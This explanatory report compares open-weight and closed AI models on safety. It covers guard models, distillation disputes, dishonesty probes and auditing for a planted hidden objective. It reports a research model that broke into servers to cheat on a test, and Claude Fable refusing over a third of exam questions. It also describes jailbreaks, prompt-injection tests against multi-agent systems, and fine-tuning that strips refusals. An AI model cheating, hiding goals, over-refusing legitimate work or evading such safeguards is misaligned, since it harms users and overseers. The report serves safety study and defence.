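Suppose the most likely score is 15 for both attempts. For attempt A, the model gives 60% to a score of 15, 30% to 16 and 10% to 14, so *R* is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.1 × 14 = 15.2. For attempt B, it gives 60% to 15, 10% to 16 and 30% to 14, so *R* is 14.8. Attempt A therefore has the higher average, although an ordinary judge would call this a tie.

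OpenAI's API doesn't return these probabilities for GPT-5.5. To get around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the two attempts in writing, then gave its reasoning and the attempts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and calculated the scores from Gemini's probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this picked the correct attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores, and eliminated the ties. Gemini's accuracy without GPT-5.5's reasoning was about 75%. Averaging GPT-5.5's own scores over sixteen evaluations raised its accuracy to 79.1%, but took sixteen times as many calls.

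Gemini 2.5 Flash is a proprietary Google model, although Kwok and colleagues call it an open verifier. Their result therefore supports the case for access to probabilities more than the case for access to weights, because Google provides the probabilities through its API. OpenAI could do the same for GPT-5.5, but it may be reluctant because detailed probabilities make it easier for a competitor to train a copy of the model.

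Someone with a model's weights can see the probability of every word, not just what a provider chooses to return. Gemini's API gave Kwok and colleagues at most the 20 most likely words at each position, which was just enough for a 20-point scale. For an experiment in training robots, they ran the open-weight Qwen 3.6 35B on their own server and used its probabilities as the reward.

### Looking inside the model

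As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These sometimes reveal things that the model's answer does not. To look for dishonesty, for example, researchers can run a model on many honest and dishonest answers, record the activations *h* and train a probe, which is a very small classifier:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

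Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. The researchers can then try the probe on new answers.

A probe that works may still be detecting something other than dishonesty, such as a nervous tone in the dishonest examples. Researchers can check this by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model runs. If the model then lies more often, the probe has probably found something that affects honesty. Neither probing nor this check is possible through an ordinary API, which returns only text and perhaps some probabilities. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that accounts of what safety training does inside a model still apply only to the models and methods studied. They want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety measures.

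In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This suggests that access to weights can help auditors, but the evidence is weak because there were only four teams and the training data was also useful. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so an auditor who downloads a model usually has less to work with than the three successful teams did.

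The owner of a closed model can give chosen auditors more access than its customers have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. But OpenAI decided who could investigate, and it has since encrypted the research model that did most of the damage and restricted access to it. Other researchers cannot study that model, although they can study GLM-5.2, which was used to help investigate the attack.

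### Open auditing tools and closed models

An auditor can use open software without open weights. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a free program for testing language models. An auditor supplies the questions, the tools the model may use and a scoring method, and can run the same test on a downloaded model or through a provider's API. Anyone with access to the model can then check how the auditor got the result.

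Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates tests of how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model simulates the people and tools in that situation over many turns while the tested model responds. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception. This lets a small team try hundreds of situations on a closed model. But Petri evaluates only what the tested model writes. If the auditor and judge are hosted models, a change to either can also alter the scores even when the tested model stays the same.

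Outside researchers have to use open models for any study that requires activations and hope that the findings also apply to closed models, which they sometimes do. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search for odd strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers had never seen, but rarely on Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the attack worked better on GPT-3.5.

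A finding from an open model is therefore a good reason to test a closed one, but a poor estimate of how often the closed one will misbehave. How often it misbehaves also depends on the safeguards around it. OpenAI believes the system-level safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the test, would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If an outside researcher finds that an open model will break into other companies' servers to cheat on a test, someone still has to check whether Claude or GPT would do it too, both with and without the safeguards. Outsiders can test with the safeguards on through the API, but they need the company's help to test with them off.

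## Who builds open safety tools, and do they depend on closed companies?

Technology companies make most of the leading open safety models. Universities and nonprofits make the rest, usually by building on a company's model or using one to label their data. Companies can't take back models they have already released, so people who rely on today's tools are unlikely to lose them. Better versions are less certain, because retraining a safety model costs money and nobody has promised to keep paying for it.

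### What companies make and what the community adds

Most of the guards compared above came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, which also run their own AI products. Nvidia made its Aegis guard by further training Meta's Llama Guard. ROOST (2025), a nonprofit that develops open safety tools, credits IBM with guard models and with software that links a list of risks to specific controls. Roblox, which runs an online game platform popular with children, has released models that screen voice and text chat.

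The main academic guards also depend on company models. Ai2 built WildGuard on a small open model from Mistral, and Peking University built Beaver-Dam-7B on Meta's first Llama model. This saved them the cost of training a general language model.

Companies often build safety tools for their own products, so releasing them costs little extra and may bring in business. Ponak notes that Zentropi, a moderation company, gives away the text version of its CoPE-B guard but offers the version that reads images only to subscribers. Mistral used its announcement of Shieldstral to promote Forge, the platform it had used to train the model.

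Outsiders have more influence over the policies that a guard model applies than over the model itself. OpenAI says that it trained gpt-oss-safeguard and that ROOST helped to find out what developers needed, tested the model and worked on the documentation. Outsiders can modify the model but can't reproduce it, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data. OpenAI also released its teen-safety policies through ROOST and invited people to extend and translate them, although it says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

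Ordinary software is easier to share than guard models. Discord wrote Osprey, a program that applies a platform's rules to events such as posts and logins, and ROOST now maintains it as open-source code. ROOST reports that Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky. A volunteer can fix a bug in Osprey with a laptop, but fixing a weakness in a guard model takes labelled examples, graphics cards and someone who knows how to train models.

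### ROOST and the Columbia Convening

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* names OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox as its founders and puts its funding at $27 million, while ROOST says $28 million. In October 2025 it opened the ROOST Model Community, where developers and moderators share guard models, policies and advice. Models in the community now include gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral, CoPE-B and a suicide-prevention guard from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

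Some of the companies that fund ROOST also make the models it recommends, which is awkward for an organisation that wants to host comparisons of them. Its staff do report the models' weaknesses. For example, when Ponak welcomed Shieldstral, Ponak mentioned that the model does less well with short policies than with detailed ones.

ROOST grew partly out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. Mozilla and Columbia University paid for the meeting. The resulting report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), reviews the available tools risk by risk and lists what was missing. Camille François, who now runs ROOST, led the report, and the other contributors included employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.

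| Gap in 2025 | Open tools released since | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that follow a platform's own policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE-B, Shieldstral, PolicyLM | Largely |
| Filters that read images as well as text | Shieldstral | Partly |
| Filters for languages other than English | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, Shieldstral | Partly |
| Detection of new child-abuse images | Coop helps human reviewers | Apparently not |
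| Filters that judge an agent's whole course of action | BraveGuard | Only a start |
| Agreed ways to test filters | Several competing benchmarks | No |

The gap in support for user-supplied policies closed fastest. According to Ponak, the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 let users supply their own. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has only 1.7 billion weights and scores a message under several categories at once.

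Child safety has proved much harder. Most existing filters compute a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image and look it up in a database of known abuse images, so they miss new images, whether photographed or generated with AI. Developers can't easily train a classifier on examples, because possessing such images is a crime in many countries and the law offers researchers little clear protection. Hashing tools can also depend on a company's permission, as Microsoft's PhotoDNA does.

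In December 2025, ROOST said some of the most urgently needed child-safety tools were still unavailable. In June 2026, it released Coop 1.0, a free console for reviewing reported content. Coop makes it easier for a small team to handle suspected abuse, but a person or a detection tool has to find the image first. ROOST did not begin studying how accurate the detection tools are until November 2026.

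Agents pose a different problem because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that makes three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning instead of a single $30,000 transfer that would trigger a check. A filter that examines one transfer at a time will miss this. Extra training on agent behaviour helped BraveGuard, but it still misses many unsafe cases.

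OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from April 2026, finds and removes personal information in text. It is useful, but it doesn't fill any of the listed gaps, because several open tools already did that job. François and colleagues wanted a shared benchmark and better ways to create realistic test data, so that people could tell which tools worked.

### Who labels the training data

Three public datasets show how researchers get the labelled examples that a guard learns from.

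| Dataset | Source of the text | Source of the labels | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (Ai2) | Mostly synthetic prompts, many from GPT-4, with answers from various models | GPT-4 for the training set, people for the test set | Allowed |
| BeaverTails (Peking University) | Prompts from earlier datasets, answers from the open model Alpaca | Paid annotators | Not allowed |
| ToxicChat (UC San Diego) | Real messages to the chatbot Vicuna | The researchers, with help from Google's Perspective API | Not allowed |

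WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat all relied in part on closed models. GPT-4's role in WildGuardMix is the most direct, and a guard model trained on GPT-4's labels will also learn the errors in them. People labelled the answers in BeaverTails, but those answers came from Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained on the output of an older OpenAI model. ToxicChat saved time by treating messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless, so any toxic messages that Perspective missed are probably still in the dataset with the wrong label.

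Cost explains these choices. Nvidia had people label all of the roughly 11,000 exchanges in its first Aegis dataset, which is about an eighth the size of WildGuardMix. A research group starting today could also use a large open model to label data, since the best ones now apply written policies almost as well as closed models.

The licences matter most to small companies. A university can train a guard on BeaverTails and publish its results, but a start-up can't use that data in a product it sells. Datasets are also hard to combine because each has its own list of harms. François and colleagues point out that merging them means relabelling, which can be expensive. Mistral's yes/no format avoids much of this relabelling, since each dataset's categories can become separate questions for the same model.

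All three datasets are mainly in English, and so were the filters from that period. François and colleagues compared about twenty filters and found that all those for ordinary text worked only in English, except Meta's, which covered eight languages, and a sentiment classifier, which covered four. Translating the examples helps up to a point, but people may not use the translated insults, and a dataset that starts in English will contain few of the slurs that matter in a language such as Amharic.

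### Distillation and the accusation against Moonshot

Having GPT-4 label examples for a smaller guard is a mild form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the fuller form, developers send the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of prompts and save its answers. They then adjust the weaker model (the student) so that it becomes more likely to write the same answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces

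loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), for *t* from 1 to *n*,

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. The loss is zero if the student is certain of every word.

The teacher's probabilities make each example more informative. If a teacher gives a message a 70% chance of being "unsafe" and a 30% chance of being "safe", its written answer is just "unsafe". A student that also receives the percentages can learn that the case was close.

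Distillation is common in open safety work. OpenFC and Goedel-Code-Prover, for example, both learned from closed models. Companies also distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both forbid.

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

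Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied similar rumours the day before. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) reports that Huang attributed K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for how well it performs. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, calling it a double standard because many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

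Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked in reply to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by building a frontier model in 15 days, as 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short. Fable had also been public for a few days in June before the export-control order took it offline.

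In February, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, which it said had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts. It had matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) describes a further report in September, which alleged that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days and shown those customers Claude's answers. The requests went through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 each, so individual accounts would not have looked very busy. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment.

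Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check its account records. Still, the allegations are specific enough to take seriously, and together they make it fairly likely that Kimi models have learned something from Claude. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of K3's ability comes from Claude.

The September allegation also affects anyone who evaluates Kimi as a safety tool. If it is true, some of the answers in a test run through Moonshot's own service may have come from Claude. Running the downloaded weights avoids this problem and also protects confidential material. The customers whose requests Moonshot allegedly passed on included an engineer who had sent working credentials and several companies' internal code.

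Dependence also runs in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. In this case, though, Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use.

Volunteers can donate their time to open-source software, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) argues that if open developers rely heavily on distillation, closed companies are paying for part of their progress. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. If Anthropic or OpenAI got better at detecting distillation, that could slow down future open models, but it wouldn't affect the ones people have already downloaded.

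### Upkeep after release

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn". That is true of the weights, the licence and the documentation, which OpenAI had to donate only once. If OpenAI lost interest, the model would still apply a forum's policy, including any new rules, as well as it does today. A guard model with fixed categories, such as ShieldGemma, would go out of date sooner.

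Other tools need continual updates. When people start using new slang or new ways to disguise a request, a guard needs new examples and retraining. OpenAI does this work for users of its moderation endpoint. Users of the open guards mostly have to rely on stated plans. OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard a preview that it would improve with feedback, and Mistral says it is still working on languages and longer documents. A platform with too few labelled decisions to retrain a guard itself will probably have to wait for a new release. Databases of known abuse images also need constant additions, which a single donation can't provide.

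Running the guard is also an ongoing expense. Hugging Face stores public models and lets people download them for free, but each platform pays for the computer that does the screening. Ponak observes that this cost often determines whether a team checks every message or only a sample. Small guards reduce the cost, and Shieldstral can even run without a graphics card if there are few messages to check.

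### The counterfeit privacy filter

Free distribution also lets criminals offer fake tools, and some did within weeks of the release of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter (the real one is openai/privacy-filter). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py.

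The loader printed fake training results so that it looked genuine. Meanwhile, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it.

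The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names matching one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by digits. The number of real victims is unknown, but the fake's popularity did not mean its files were safe.

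Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer found six more repositories from another account with a nearly identical loader, under names that included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and versions of Qwen. Users who followed the link from the developer's own website would have avoided all of them. A company can also have one person check a model and store a copy for everyone else. It should be suspicious of any model that comes with a script to run. Customers of a proprietary API don't download weights, but they usually install software to connect to it, and criminals counterfeit that software too.

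## Do open-weight models have weaker safeguards, and can they be made to last?

As released, leading open-weight models tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests than the best closed models, although some closed models have weak safeguards too. People who run an open model themselves can also leave out the filters used with hosted models and train the model to stop refusing. No known defence stops a determined user from doing this.

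A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, such as refusing to write malware. A system-level safeguard is a protection around a hosted model, such as an input filter, monitoring or an account ban. People often cite evidence about one kind as if it proved something about the other. An open model may have good model-level safeguards at release but none a week later in a copy running on someone's own server.

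### What GLM-5.2 refused

Two tests of GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, seem to contradict each other. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its safeguards mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found almost no safeguards.

| Tester | What the model had to do | Result for GLM-5.2 |
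|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Answer 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | Build working attacks in 10 software tasks | Refused none |
| CAISI | Answer sensitive biology questions | Refused more than other Chinese models, far fewer than US ones |
| SaferAI | Carry out offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

The wording of the requests explains much of the difference. Many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses, so CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each of its 30 requests. In the software tasks, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch for the flaw, and asked for the most powerful attack it could build. Nothing in these tasks suggested malicious intent, and GLM-5.2 kept working for as long as the test allowed. SaferAI's cyber tasks were probably more like these than like the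 30 requests.

GLM-5.2 therefore refuses only people who announce bad intentions, which a sensible attacker won't do. The two tests' biology results are harder to reconcile, most likely because the tests used different questions. CAISI also scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so its biology result provides little evidence of how much an attacker would gain.

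GLM-5.2 did well in other respects. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and kept the most effective one for each model. On the malicious cyber requests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they would hijack the model while it worked as an assistant. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the closed US ones.

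CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights without adding a filter, and tested the US models with their companies' filters switched on. This comparison matches what a user of each would get, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the weights, because a filter may have blocked some of the requests that the US models appeared to refuse. Trained refusals can still be strong without a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of OpenAI's test requests for attack techniques even with its usual filters off.

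### Newer models and wider rankings

Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in August it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Only selected security partners had access during that time.

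The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models "with their safeguards on". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, and the quoted phrase again suggests that a bare model was compared with a protected service. Even so, safeguards that fail against simple techniques in at least 64% of tests are weak.

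Open-weight models also tend to do worse in broader rankings, with exceptions among both open and closed models. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks 31 models on capability and on security. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank fourth and sixth on capability but 24th and 28th on security. But MiniMax-M3, also open, ranks ninth on capability and tenth on security, while the closed Grok 4.5 has the same mismatch between capability and security as GLM-5.2. F5 sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in a December comparison of how AI agents behave.

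A high refusal rate can mean that a model's safeguards are blocking legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a similar case with Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In tests by Vals AI, Fable scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered any question that Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Fable's safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions in a standard exam. Similarly strict filters also hindered Hugging Face's investigators.

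### Protection that belongs to the host

A team that replaces a hosted model with a downloaded one may lose a filter it didn't know it had. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in systems where several AI agents divide up a task. They hid instructions in a tool's results or in the agents' shared memory, and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. They recorded what stopped each failed attack. They also put the malicious instruction directly in the user's prompt, and then reworded it.

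| Model | Weights | Hidden attacks the host's filter stopped | Hidden attacks the model resisted | Hidden attacks that succeeded | Success of direct attacks | Success of reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | Closed | 54 | 36 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | – | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | – | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | – | 84 | 6 | 80% | 63% |
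| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | – | 90 | 0 | 77% | 57% |

GPT-5 and the small open Llama both resisted every hidden attack, but Azure's filter blocked 54 (60%) of the attacks on GPT-5 before they reached the model. GPT-5 might have resisted many of those anyway. The final score doesn't distinguish attacks the filter blocked from those the model resisted, so someone who saw only that score might move the system to a host without the filter and assume it was just as safe.

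These results don't support a general claim that open models are less safe. Direct attacks succeeded much more often against the two open models, but those models are tiny and had no filter in front of them. Of 30 reworded attacks, 20 succeeded against GPT-5, 19 against Qwen and 17 against Llama, which is too close to rank the models.

The researchers then built a filter that the operator controls. ChannelGuard checks text at six points where it passes between the user, the agents, their tools and their memory. A small program turns each sentence *s* into a list of numbers, **e**(*s*), that represents its meaning, and compares it with the lists for 20 known attack phrases *b*:

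risk = max cos(**e**(*s*), **e**(*b*)), over every sentence *s* and every phrase *b*.

The cosine is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing. ChannelGuard blocks a text if the risk is 0.60 or more. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it passes on only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it passes on the whole text. ChannelGuard uses the highest value for any single sentence, so an attacker can't hide a malicious line in a long harmless passage.

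With ChannelGuard in place, direct attacks succeeded 3% of the time on Qwen and 10% on Llama. Nearly all of the reduction came from the check on the user's prompt, and success rates rose most of the way back when the researchers removed it. Reworded attacks got through almost as often as before, since a list of 20 phrases can't cover every way of saying the same thing. The full system also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review the agents' work, so it depended partly on a closed model.

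An operator who runs an open model can therefore rebuild some of the safeguards a host provides, using a tool like ChannelGuard or one of the guard models compared earlier. This protects the operator and its customers from outsiders. But no filter, however accurate, can stop an operator who wants to misuse the model, because that operator can leave the filter out.

### Why trained refusals come off

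A model gains most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, from a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests. This second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain something dangerous is usually still capable of explaining it.

A model's knowledge and its refusals are stored in the same weights. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, and the process that taught the model to refuse can also teach it to comply. This takes far less work than training a model from scratch, because the model keeps most of what it has learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious. It also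 notes that people have published thousands of open text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. Someone who wants to misuse a model may therefore only have to download one of these.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open model on harmless examples, such as its own customer-service records, can end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original. The company should repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning rather than rely on the developer's results.

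CAISI tested only models whose trained refusals were intact, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The bound may be fairly tight for building software attacks, because GLM-5.2 never refused those tasks and there were no refusals to remove. It is probably much looser for biology, where the model refused some questions.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

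A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by using software to find and remove documents on a hazardous subject from the training text before training begins. Because the model never learned the subject, anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to train it on that subject first. Refusal training, by contrast, hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

The best results so far are in biology. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (the two groups overlap) in which filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting model had much less knowledge of biological threats and resisted thousands of steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training on them. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

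Filtering does not always work. OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it's hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. Filtering seems to work best for removing whole fields of technical knowledge. It works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness, and for narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can piece these together from the remaining data.

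Computer security may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software exploits would be less useful to criminals, but it would also have done little to help Hugging Face work out what the attackers' commands did.

A model can also look up information missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. Many people now run models with web search, which weakens the protection that filtering provides. Some protection may remain, because human experts are better than beginners at finding technical information, and a filtered model could likewise be worse at it than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

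### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to let the model learn dangerous knowledge but try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Some developers simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. Others try to erase the knowledge after training, or replace it with false beliefs about dangerous procedures. All these methods aim for tamper resistance, which is how well a model-level safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

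Papers that propose defences against hostile training often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand a few hundred when other researchers test them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, some malicious and some accidental, and typically tried 40 settings for each kind. Then they asked the models harmful questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and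 convincing.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge test. Without that condition, some tampered models complied with everything but lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, could fall from 59% to 18% on the test, which would make it of little use to a criminal.

Every model failed, with the worst attack on each producing a harm score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Two larger models did no better in preliminary tests, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93. The benchmark has not tested models as large as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but these results don't suggest that size protects a model.

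The hardened versions did little to change this. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but its score on the knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it, so few people would choose to use it. The researchers also applied seven defences to three base models themselves. On two of those models, four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of an undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to 7% to 9%, about what guessing would achieve on a test where most questions have ten options, and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70.

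The results were very different against a weaker attack, which may explain why the original papers are so optimistic. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful, a carefully tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned this way brought the score below 0.82 at any setting. Booster might therefore help a company whose customers fine-tune models carelessly, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

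TamperBench studied defences that make a model refuse, so it did not cover data filtering. Filtering remains the more promising approach for biology, though it has not been tested against a comparable range of attacks.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 by training the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks, then measuring what the modified version could do. The gpt-oss model card reports that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability, and OpenAI released the original model's weights.

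This test is a sounder basis for releasing a model than its refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on a protection that users can remove. It was also demanding, since OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers. But the conclusion depends on where the company sets its threshold, and it can go out of date if people find better ways to train the model or connect it to more powerful tools.

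Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues went through the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025.

| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of deliberately modified versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |

The nine with no reported tampering test include DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, though a developer may have run a test without mentioning it. Some of the six reports that mention data selection describe it in the later stages of training, when most of the knowledge is already in the model. The August 2026 version of the paper still covers only models from before mid-October 2025, so it doesn't include Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web,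 Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

Developers have little to gain from publishing test results, since a good result would win few customers and a bad one would embarrass the company or delay the release. OpenAI had an unusual reason to run the test because it also sells closed models and had already committed to danger thresholds for them.

### Hosted safeguards fail too

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't guarantee that its safeguards work. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that breaking either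 would cost at least about $14,000.

Breaking the safeguards of the weaker closed models therefore costs not much more than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues give for tampering with an open one. The two figures measure different kinds of work, but they make it hard to argue that every closed model is safer than every open one.

Defenders of closed models reply that a provider can repair the damage. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic addressed the jailbreak behind the export-control order on Claude Fable 5, and that the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which at one point had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

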